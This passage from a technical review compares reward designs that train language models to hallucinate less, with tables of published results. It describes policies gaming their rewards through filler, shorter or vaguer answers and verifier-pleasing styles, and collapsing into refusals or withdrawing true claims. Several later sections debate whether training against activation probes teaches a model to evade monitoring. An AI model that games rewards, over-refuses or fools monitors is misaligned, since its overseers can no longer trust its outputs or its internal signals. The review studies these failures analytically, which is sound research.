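checklist precision = consistent items / (consistent + contradicted items)

Neither says anything about claims that are not on the list. A third reward, truthfulness, is the average score that another model gives to all the claims in the answer. This model learned from claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, and estimates whether a new claim is true without looking anything up. The full reward in the main experiment is:

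reward = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × checklist precision + 0.5 × truthfulness + 0.1 × quality + length penalty + format penalty

The quality score comes from a general preference model and is meant to keep answers readable. The length penalty is zero up to 850 tokens and then falls steadily to −1 at 2,048 tokens. A response in the wrong format loses 1.

Suppose an answer has 20 claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.9. It matches six of 11 checklist items, contradicts one and omits four. The table shows how much various changes to this answer would add to the reward through the three factual terms. It assumes the average truthfulness score stays at 0.9 except where an irrelevant fact is added.

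| Change to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Correct the contradicted item | +0.058 |
| Delete the contradicted item | +0.036 |
| Cover one missing item | +0.027 |
| Add an irrelevant fact with a truthfulness score of 1 | +0.002 |

Adding an irrelevant fact increases the reward less than a tenth as much as adding a missing item from the list. The increase comes from a higher truthfulness average, but the length penalty limits how many such facts the policy can add. Correcting an error also increases the reward more than deleting it, which a reward for precision alone does not guarantee.

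Scoring answers requires no searching once the checklists exist. In the Baidu setup, scoring took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. Preparing the checklists and training the scoring models took about 20 hours, but later runs can reuse them.

### How much the checklist helps

The next table gives precision and recall, in that order, for Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32 for LongWiki and 64 for the other two tests, capped at 100 percent. It does not refer to the checklist.

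| Model and training | LongWiki | LongFact | FACTORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, examples in the prompt | 43.5 / 66.1 | 68.5 / 61.4 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
| Base model, GRPO with FActScore | 47.3 / 53.2 | 69.0 / 63.4 | 31.8 / 25.3 |
| Base model, KLCF | 55.2 / 68.1 | 70.4 / 77.6 | 35.0 / 29.6 |
| Instruct model | 54.8 / 54.8 | 78.8 / 41.2 | 38.8 / 19.3 |
| Instruct model, KLCF | 58.0 / 70.8 | 80.8 / 68.6 | 39.8 / 29.0 |

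KLCF did better than the FActScore reward on both measures in all three tests. With the instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions, it mainly made answers more detailed, raising recall by 10 to 27 points but precision by only one to three. On LongFact, the averages imply roughly seven unsupported claims per answer before training and ten after it. This is a rough estimate, but the same calculation also gives an increase on the other two tests, so the total number of errors probably rose. Meta's reward, by contrast, halved the number of unsupported claims.

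A simpler reward performed almost as well as KLCF. Li, Wang and colleagues started from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and combined FActScore with a reward for the number of claims. KLCF scored only two to three points higher on precision and one to five points higher on recall. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of its starting model. On LongFact, it chose KLCF's answers in 79.3 percent of comparisons and those of the simpler reward in 70.3 percent. GPT-4.1 was instructed to judge factuality and comprehensiveness, so these win rates may reflect extra detail as well as relevance.

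The experiments with different weights show what each part contributes. All the policies below started from the 14B base model and kept the quality, length and format terms.

| Coverage / checklist precision / truthfulness | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate | FACTORY win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ / ⅔ / 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 49.0% | 69.5% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
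| ¼ / ¼ / ½ (chosen) | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 / ⅓ / ⅔ | 67.9% | 43.4% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

With the checklist terms alone, precision on LongWiki was slightly below that of the untrained model. The policy covered more facts, but the reward did not discourage errors outside the list. With truthfulness alone, precision reached 72.4 percent, but recall fell to little more than half its original level and GPT-4.1 rarely preferred the answers. The policy had learned to say less, a problem that Meta's team warned about but did not see in their own precision-only run. Meta's run used a different starting model and verifier, so the difference in results has no single obvious cause. In this paper's experiments, the coverage term prevents the problem, since recall dropped sharply in both runs without it.

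Li, Wang and colleagues chose their weights by comparing results on the benchmarks they report, so those weights probably look a little better than they would on new questions. The evaluation also used the model that had labeled the training claims, Qwen2.5-72B, and mostly the same copy of Wikipedia, so part of the gain may come from claims that the model misjudges in both training and evaluation.

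For the 14B policy, about 17 percent of the extracted claims had too little evidence in Wikipedia for a verdict, more than four times as many as Wikipedia refuted. These claims went into neither the checklists nor the truthfulness model's training data, yet the model has to score such claims whenever the policy writes them. It was 83 percent accurate on a test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, but its accuracy could be much lower on invented details that no source mentions.

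KLCF's checklist includes a fact only if the untrained model stated it in at least one of eight attempts, so training mostly encourages the policy to state reliably what it could already state sometimes. This suits questions answered from memory, but when a user supplies documents, an answer may need facts that the untrained model never knew, and the checklist would not contain them.

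## All-or-nothing and three-way rewards for the whole answer (2025)

KLCF's reward adds up six terms. In October 2025, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI proposed a much simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR) gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no factual error in it and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one wrong date scores the same as a page of made-up claims. A month earlier, researchers at Meta and the University of Virginia had posted TruthRL, a three-way reward for short factual questions that scores "I don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one.

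### Checking a whole answer in one pass

The RAR team took its training questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and kept those whose responses contained checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google using each question's reference response and stored up to ten web pages, dropping questions with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored passages that best match the policy's answer. Qwen3-32B then reads the question, answer and passages together and looks for contradictions. This check was two to four times as fast as VeriScore, which checks claims one by one.

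The verifier is instructed to fail an answer only if it contradicts the passages. Omissions and statements that the passages don't mention don't count as errors. The invented founder of *Arthur's Magazine* would pass unless the stored pages named the real one. This could let a lot of unsupported text go unpenalized, since most claims that VeriScore rejects are unconfirmed, not contradicted.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1, the same as a perfect answer. A poem or an opinion with no checkable claims also receives 1. Attempting a question therefore never earns a higher reward than refusing it, however confident the policy is. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model favors answering.

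### What the drift penalty preserves

Training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. In theory, the best policy for this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With a binary reward, every error-free answer gets the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change. Answers with errors become exp(1/β) times less likely relative to error-free ones. The RAR experiments used a β of 0.001 or 0.003, which would almost eliminate erroneous answers. The version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presented at ICML in 2026 includes a similar theoretical result.

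Ideal training would therefore produce the starting model with its wrong answers removed. Suppose that model answers an easy question correctly 70 percent of the time, wrongly 28 percent of the time, and otherwise says "I don't know". Without the wrong answers, it would be correct 97 percent of the time and abstain 3 percent of the time. On an obscure question that it either gets wrong or declines to answer, it would always abstain. The policy would learn to abstain mainly where it lacks knowledge, even though the reward treats all refusals alike.

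But removing answers that contain errors also favors short ones. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-claim answer has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of being entirely correct, and a five-claim answer has about a 77 percent chance. If the starting model wrote each length half the time, removing the answers with errors would reduce the long answers' share from 50 to 32 percent.

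Real training can shorten answers much further. In one ablation with β at 0.001, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In theory, β shouldn't affect the choice among error-free answers, but many policies can earn nearly the full reward, and a weak drift penalty does little to steer training towards the one closest to the starting model. The main experiments used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the safe value probably depends on the model.

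### Is a binary score harder to exploit?

The RAR team argues that partial credit lets a policy raise its reward without removing any errors, for example by adding true filler. Under binary RAR, filler doesn't raise the reward, whether or not the answer contains an error. *Physics-R1* (2026) gives a similar reason for preferring a binary reward in physics, where a five-part alternative gave credit for formatting that a model could produce without solving the problem.

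The RAR team tested three other rewards, each of which reduced the quality of open-ended answers:

- VeriScore converted to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5, remained sensitive to writing style.
- The share of claims that the evidence did not contradict led the policy to write true but less relevant statements.
- A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier led the policy to adopt styles that the verifier favored.

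The first result shows that having only two possible scores is not enough. However, a pass mark of 0.5 gives full credit to an answer with nearly half its claims unsupported, so answers can still contain plenty of filler. The team didn't test requiring every VeriScore claim to pass, which would have separated the effect of the all-or-nothing rule from the effect of counting only contradictions.

A binary score removes the incentive to add filler, but a policy can still earn the full reward with vaguer or shorter answers, and the run with a weak drift penalty produced such answers. The ICML summary's claim that models can't cheat this way is therefore too strong.

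### Results on Qwen3

The next table compares binary RAR with a continuous VeriScore reward. The first four columns give hallucination rates, so lower is better. For biographies and WildHallucinations, which require long answers, the rate is the percentage of claims that are wrong. For PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), it is the percentage of questions answered wrongly when the model is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval compares answers to open-ended requests, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability.

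| Model and reward | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ability average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| 8B, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 50.5 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| 4B, VeriScore | 61.1 | 32.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
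| 4B, binary RAR | 46.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rate on every test, although the 8B models were practically tied on WildHallucinations. The 8B policy's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the statements it left out in this run were mostly false.

On short questions, the improvement came from abstaining. The 8B policy declined to answer 55 percent of PopQA questions and 28 percent of GPQA questions. On PopQA, it abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong: wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points, while correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 percent of all questions. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both tests was about the same as before training, so the policy had kept its knowledge.

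The comparison of general abilities is less clear. The team stopped training if any ability test fell by more than 10 percent, so the scores partly reflect that choice. They stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, which also gave those policies less time to reduce hallucinations. A relevance term like Meta's might have prevented much of the drop on AlpacaEval, but the team doesn't mention one in their description of the VeriScore reward.

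Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found almost no difference between the VeriScore and binary RAR rewards in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained four models with each reward and scored them on five sets of questions that call for long answers. The score combines factual precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with VeriScore and 68.1 with binary RAR, while Qwen3-8B's stayed within half a point of its original 65.6 with either.

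That result is hard to reconcile with the original experiment. If binary RAR had removed most of the false claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies and kept the true ones, the combined score should have risen clearly, but it only went from 39.9 to 40.1. Luo and colleagues used different training questions and were testing binary RAR as a competitor to their own method, so their run may not have been a close replication.

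### TruthRL and the value of "I don't know"

Binary RAR never gives the policy a reason to risk an answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set that risk explicitly by giving a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the policy has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This exceeds the reward of zero for abstaining when p is above 50 percent. As a baseline, Wei and colleagues also trained models with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which treats an abstention as a wrong answer. They call this reward binary, but it creates the opposite incentive to binary RAR.

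| Response | Right-or-wrong baseline | TruthRL | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Confidence at which answering beats abstaining | Above 0% | Above 50% | Never |

GRPO applies TruthRL's threshold through the group average. An abstention gets a positive advantage when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and a negative advantage when it has more correct answers than wrong ones. For example, in a group with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.54.

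If the reward for abstaining is a, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being correct exceeds (1 + a)/2, so changing a moves the threshold. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
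| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As expected, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers, by 7.5 points. It also reduced correct answers by 1.1 points, a good trade for most uses. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced correct answers more than wrong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

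### With and without retrieved documents

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG alone and tested on four question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The next table gives the average percentages of correct and wrong answers, in that order. Almost all the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model and reward | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7 / 61.4 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
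| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 28.6 / 70.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6 / 12.9 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

TruthRL greatly reduced wrong answers in every case. It also gave fewer correct answers than the untrained models, except for Llama with documents, which gained 6.7 points. The right-or-wrong reward gave more correct answers but almost eliminated abstention, so without documents it also increased wrong answers.

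Which policy is better depends on the harm a wrong answer does. For Llama with documents, TruthRL gives 7.8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong reward, but 28.9 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, Qwen trained with TruthRL abstained on 83 percent of the questions even with documents, and its correct answers fell from 11.5 to 8.4 percent.

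### When the policy stops answering

TruthRL's threshold is 50 percent only if the verifier marks correct answers as correct. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B to compare each response with a reference answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced that model with a simple rule-based check, the policy abstained on 96 percent of CRAG questions and got none right.

False alarms could explain this collapse. Suppose the check rejects 40 percent of correct answers, perhaps because their wording differs from the reference. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy is more than 83 percent likely to be right. If the check rejects half of correct answers, answering never has a higher expected reward.

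*KARL* (2026) describes another reason the policy can stop answering under the same +1, 0 and −1 rewards. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions had the most influence on when the policy abstained, and they always push it towards abstaining. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

Amatya and colleagues saw similar collapses with KnowRL, a method that gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above two thirds. Training collapsed into refusals whenever the team used the published learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage. KnowRL's released model also refused most questions in SimpleQA, a factual test, but its score still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 because the metric excludes refusals.

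### What one error costs in a long answer

A single score suits a question with a one-line answer. Under binary RAR, a long answer with one wrong date among 20 claims gets the same zero reward as a complete fabrication, and basic GRPO penalizes the 19 correct claims too. The policy also gets no reward for reducing ten errors to one.

The table shows how often all eight answers in a group would fail, leaving no training signal, if each had 20 claims and errors were again independent.

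| Accuracy of each claim | Chance that an answer is wholly right | Chance that all eight answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 3% |
| 90% | 12% | 35% |
| 80% | 1% | 91% |

In practice, errors often cluster. A model that confuses two people, for example, will get many details wrong in the same answer. For a given average accuracy, this clustering leaves more answers wholly correct than the table suggests.

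Before training, about 70 percent of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were wrong, so almost every group of long biographies should fail. Binary RAR may have worked anyway because the training questions were everyday requests and the verifier passed claims it could not check. Some short or hedged answers would also have passed.

A stricter pass mark can leave the model very little to learn from. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that only 21 of 6,000 answers scored above zero under a pass-or-fail reward. Some of the failures had met about 90 percent of the grading criteria. With six answers per group, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups gave no signal. According to *SEVA* (2026), this happens whenever an output needs several parts that the model can't reliably get right together.

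*Physics-R1* drops questions whose sampled answers all pass or all fail. This saves computation, but the policy learns nothing from the questions it always gets wrong, where it most needs to learn to abstain.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, under which any sentence without support fails the answer. In early runs with a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, answers became much shorter within a few steps, so they added a fixed penalty for very short ones. They also tried a mixed reward:

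reward = 0.5 × grounded + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preferred

The first term is 1 only if the whole answer is grounded. Coverage measures how much of a prepared list of key points the answer includes, and the last term is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. The table shows results, averaged over two judges, on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document.

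| Model and reward | Grounded answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Qwen, all-or-nothing | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Qwen, mixed | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Llama-8B, before training | 37% | 62% | 18.4 |
| Llama, all-or-nothing | 76% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Llama, mixed | 77% | 70% | 13.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of grounded answers, but the policies wrote less than half as many factual sentences and covered fewer of the key points, even with the penalty for very short answers. For Llama, the mixed reward produced just as many grounded answers as the all-or-nothing reward, with far better coverage. For Qwen, it improved coverage but lowered grounding by 23 points.

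The mixed reward's grounding term is also all-or-nothing, so it still gives no credit for removing only some errors. The mixed reward works by also rewarding the policy for covering key points and winning the comparison. An ungrounded answer that covers every key point and wins the comparison earns 0.5, the same as a grounded answer that covers none and loses.

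## Features as rewards: scoring corrections from the model's own activations (2026)

The verifiers in the earlier designs all evaluate an answer from its text. But a language model also computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from those activations, such as whether a claim is probably false. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, used probes to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR).

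RLFR flags a false claim to the policy and rewards a good correction. The false claim itself does not lower the reward.

### Four probes and one grader

LongFact++ supplied about 20,000 training prompts that call for long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, answered each prompt up to four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then listed the checkable claims and looked each one up on the web twice. Of about five million claims, it found 65 percent supported and 23 percent unsupported. The rest had too little evidence or received conflicting verdicts.

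Prasad and colleagues gave Gemma the 1.14 million unsupported claims and asked it to maintain, retract or correct each one. Gemma maintained 39 percent of them. It tried to correct 48 percent, but Gemini judged that only 15 percent of the corrections it graded fixed the error without adding a new one. Retractions were less common but more often successful, and 69 percent withdrew the right part of the claim.

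These labels trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The localization probe marks which tokens belong to the same claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is hallucinated.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the claim.
- The retraction probe does the same for retractions.

On held-out answers, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, so it would score a random hallucinated claim above a random supported one 94 percent of the time.

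A model's activations may contain information that a claim is false even when the model states it. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, suggests two possible reasons. The model may not reliably identify when it is supposed to be factual, since it also writes fiction, or its fact-checking may happen in a part of the network that has little influence on the output.

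Gemma uses this information less well when it grades in words. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 repairs for each flagged claim, then chose one using either the probes or Gemma's written grades. The probes raised the success rate from 17 percent for a single repair to 34 percent, while the written grades raised it only to 22 percent. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on those written grades hallucinated more than before. The probes had an advantage in the selection test, though, because they had learned from more than 600,000 repairs graded by Gemini, while the written grading relied only on a prompt.

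### What the policy is paid for

During training, the policy writes an answer and a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads it. The first two probes run on the frozen copy's activations and flag any claim with an estimated probability of hallucination of at least 0.7. The policy then writes 32 possible repairs for a flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward for each as a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

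The frozen copy judges legibility and relevance by reading the repair. Relevance here includes being specific about what was wrong. The detailed rules depart from a pure product in a few places. An illegible or overlong repair scores −0.2, and a retraction can earn at most about two thirds as much as a correction:

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

The weight λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40 percent of the repairs. The next table gives examples with λ at 0 and at 0.5.

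| Response to a flagged claim | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific correction, probe score 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specific correction, probe score 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Specific retraction, probe score 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Retraction that doesn't say what was wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Text that maintains the claim | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled text | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Without λ, training would do little to teach the policy to fix hallucinations, because retracting them is easier. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted 50 percent of the hallucinations that the probes caught and fixed fewer than 3 percent, a lower rate than before training. By step 360, it fixed 17 percent and retracted 36 percent.

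The quota also affects how often the policy attempts uncertain corrections. If a retraction would score 0.9 and the probes are well calibrated, a correction has a higher expected reward than the retraction when its chance of being right exceeds 59 percent with λ at 0, but only 26 percent with λ at 0.5. The 40 percent target is not based on how often Gemma can produce the right answer. If a policy could rarely produce right answers on a subject, λ would keep rising until bad corrections were worth attempting.

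As in GRPO, a repair's advantage depends on how it compares with the other repairs in its group, and all 32 repairs in a group concern the same claim. The number of errors in the original answer therefore doesn't affect the advantage, so the policy gains nothing by writing less or by adding errors that are easy to repair. This probably explains why RLFR did not shrink answers the way several earlier rewards did. The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

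### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR made Gemma 58 percent less likely to hallucinate on 999 test prompts when the trained policy ran together with the probes. When the probes flag a claim, the policy writes 32 repairs. The system keeps those that take the most common action, adds the one the reward probe scores highest to the answer, and the policy continues writing from there. The false claim stays in the answer, followed by something like "actually, let me check that" and the repair.

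| Stage | Hallucinated claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, no repairs | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Repairs placed in the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Successful repairs counted, minus true claims damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 points. Even that improvement is a little surprising, because the reward was based on the repairs, not the answers. Learning to repair claims apparently also made the policy somewhat less likely to invent them.

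The 35 points come from hallucinations that the policy no longer writes after a repair interrupts it. Repairing an early error can stop the policy from building on it, and having its own corrections in context may make the policy write more cautiously. The drop in the number of claims explains little of the reduction, since inserting repairs reduced claims by about 7 percent, to 59.1, but hallucinated claims by 39 percent. However, a claim that Gemini could not settle does not count as hallucinated, so a shift towards claims that are hard to check would also lower the hallucination count.

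Much of this effect doesn't depend on the training. According to Goodfire, inserting the untrained model's repairs produced a 24.9 percent reduction of the same kind. Comparing the total reductions when each flagged claim gets a single repair helps show what training adds. The 6 and 57 percent figures below are calculated from the paper's published averages.

| Model | Repairs kept separate | Repairs inserted |
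|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 6% | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the probes' training data | 10% | 39% |
| RLFR | 31% | 57% |

Reinforcement learning adds about 25 points either way. It clearly beats supervised fine-tuning on the same data, although Prasad and colleagues evaluated the fine-tuned model on only one seed. Choosing the best of 32 repairs adds only one point to the trained policy's total.

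The system can repair only the hallucinations its probes flag. With repairs inserted, 85 percent of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinated (precision), and the probes caught 56 percent of all hallucinations (recall). Of those caught, the policy fixed 22 percent, correctly retracted 36 percent and mishandled 42 percent. It therefore fixed or correctly retracted about a third of all the hallucinations it wrote. These figures count whole claims, so they are not comparable with the span scores of text-based detectors.

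### True claims withdrawn, and other side effects

If the probes flag a true claim by mistake, the policy earns nothing for maintaining it but at least 0.065 for any legible and specific retraction, because the probe score has a floor. The retraction probe can't be relied on to give a low score to retractions of true claims, since it was trained only on repairs of unsupported ones.

Before training, Gemma maintained about 37 percent of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, but after training it maintained almost none. The harm is modest in this test, at roughly one true claim per answer, and the 58 percent figure already accounts for it. It would grow with a less precise monitor, or on easier questions where fewer of the flagged claims are false. The trained policy might also retract correct statements too readily when a user wrongly challenges them, though Prasad and colleagues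 did not test that.

Inserted repairs derailed about 3 percent of answers. In one answer about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a false statement about a raid. Later it wrongly said it had never heard of the case, then alternated between discussing the case and taking back what it had said.

Without inserted repairs, the trained policy's answers changed little in quality. Gemini, acting as the judge, chose them over the original model's in 50.9 percent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Its instructions included accuracy, but 1.8 fewer hallucinations in an answer with more than 60 claims may be too few to affect its choices.

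The score moved by a point or less on nine of ten standard benchmarks. On the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, it fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Prasad and colleagues describe the results as comparable, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall might reflect a change in how the policy words its answers, because the test software extracts them from free text and seems to do so poorly. For example, it gave the original Gemma 23.3 on the MATH benchmark, where Google reports 83.8.

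### The cost of the reward, and who graded the result

Scoring repairs with the probes for the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours of reward computation on 128 processors and cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search for the same steps would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much.

That comparison leaves out the cost of the probes' training labels. Gemini checked five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same price per search, this would cost around $58,000 in fees, which reduces the saving on a single run to five- or sixfold. Later runs on the same model can reuse the probes, so the saving grows with each one.

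Gemini also found the claims, checked them and graded the repairs in the test, using largely the same prompts and tools as for the training labels. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, training can reward it and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate. An evaluation by people, or by an unrelated model with its own way of finding evidence, would be more convincing.

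### Does training against a probe teach evasion?

Some AI safety researchers object to any use of probes in training. A model penalized for activations that reveal bad behavior might change the activations but keep the behavior, and developers would lose a tool for monitoring it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to Goodfire's wider research plans, calling them an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique".

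Goodfire replies that the reward probes run on the frozen copy of the model. The reward never uses the policy's own activations, so the policy can't raise its score by representing the same false sentence differently. It can still learn to write text that the probes score too highly. The legibility and relevance checks and the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model are meant to limit this.

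Goodfire also argues that the frozen copy stops the training gradient from flowing through the probe. This is true but not specific to RLFR. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a mid-2026 review on LessWrong, points out that standard reinforcement learning for language models never sends gradients through the reward. Even without those gradients, a policy's activations can drift during training in ways that happen to make a probe's scores wrong, and the frozen copy prevents such drift from affecting the reward.

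The best evidence against evasion is that Gemini's grades improved along with the probe scores. When the policy wrote one repair per hallucination and the repairs were kept separate, the share of hallucinations that Gemini graded as fixed or retracted tripled, from 17 to 52 percent. This should not have happened if the policy had only learned to raise its probe scores. However, the probes were trained to imitate Gemini, so its grades are not fully independent of theirs.

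Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations and used them to choose among 32 repairs. The chosen repairs succeeded about 55 percent of the time, whether the probes ran on activations from the policy or from the frozen copy. The classification probe detected 61 percent of the trained policy's hallucinations, compared with 62 percent of the original model's. So the policy's activations had not drifted enough to stop the probes from working.

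Goodfire takes this as a sign that the probes remain useful after training, but they became less useful for choosing repairs. Picking the best of 32 repairs raised the success rate from 17 to 31 percent before training, but only from 52 to 55 percent afterwards. Perhaps the trained policy already writes the kind of repair that the probes score highly, so the scores differ little. The probes may also have become worse at distinguishing the policy's good repairs from its bad ones. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

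Using a probe as the reward can also make a model worse. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project. A probe on the model's activations recognized correct solutions almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), and using it to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy by 12 points. When the same probe supplied the reward, accuracy fell by 25 points because the model learned stylistic habits that the probe associated with correct solutions. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact checker's verdict prevented the collapse.

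RLFR has no exact checker to multiply by, and its legibility and relevance checks don't test whether a repair is true. It differs from the arithmetic experiment in other ways too, including its larger model, frozen copy and more complex type of probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites earlier work in which policies learned to evade simple linear probes but not attention-based ones, the type RLFR uses for its reward. The task may also matter, because the LessWrong review suggests that honest behavior is easy to find here, since a model can readily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Prasad and colleagues report no run without the frozen copy, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from it.

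Over 360 steps, writing better repairs was easier for the policy than fooling the probes, but the researchers say this could plausibly change with further optimization. Goodfire's leaders accepted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 podcast, that such techniques are immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models for now. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* a few months later that policies in its experiments sometimes evade the probe and sometimes don't. He would not yet use the approach on properties critical to alignment, such as deception. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that studying the question is reasonable because there is no other way to learn whether these methods help.

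Goodfire has since reproduced RLFR on Silico, its own research platform, so this is not an independent replication. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (October 2026) describes a related design that uses activations for an ordinary penalty instead. Three copies of a model divide the work of planning searches, selecting evidence and writing an answer. A frozen critic estimates the answer's hallucination risk from the activity of the model's attention heads. The final reward, which all three copies share, combines a penalty based on that risk with a score for matching the reference answer. Unlike RLFR, this design lowers the reward for the answer itself when the critic rates it as risky, so the policy could gain by writing in a style that the critic rates as safe. The score for matching the reference should discourage the policy from leaving the answer out.

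## BALTO: penalties on wrong tokens, balanced by credit for supported ones (2026)

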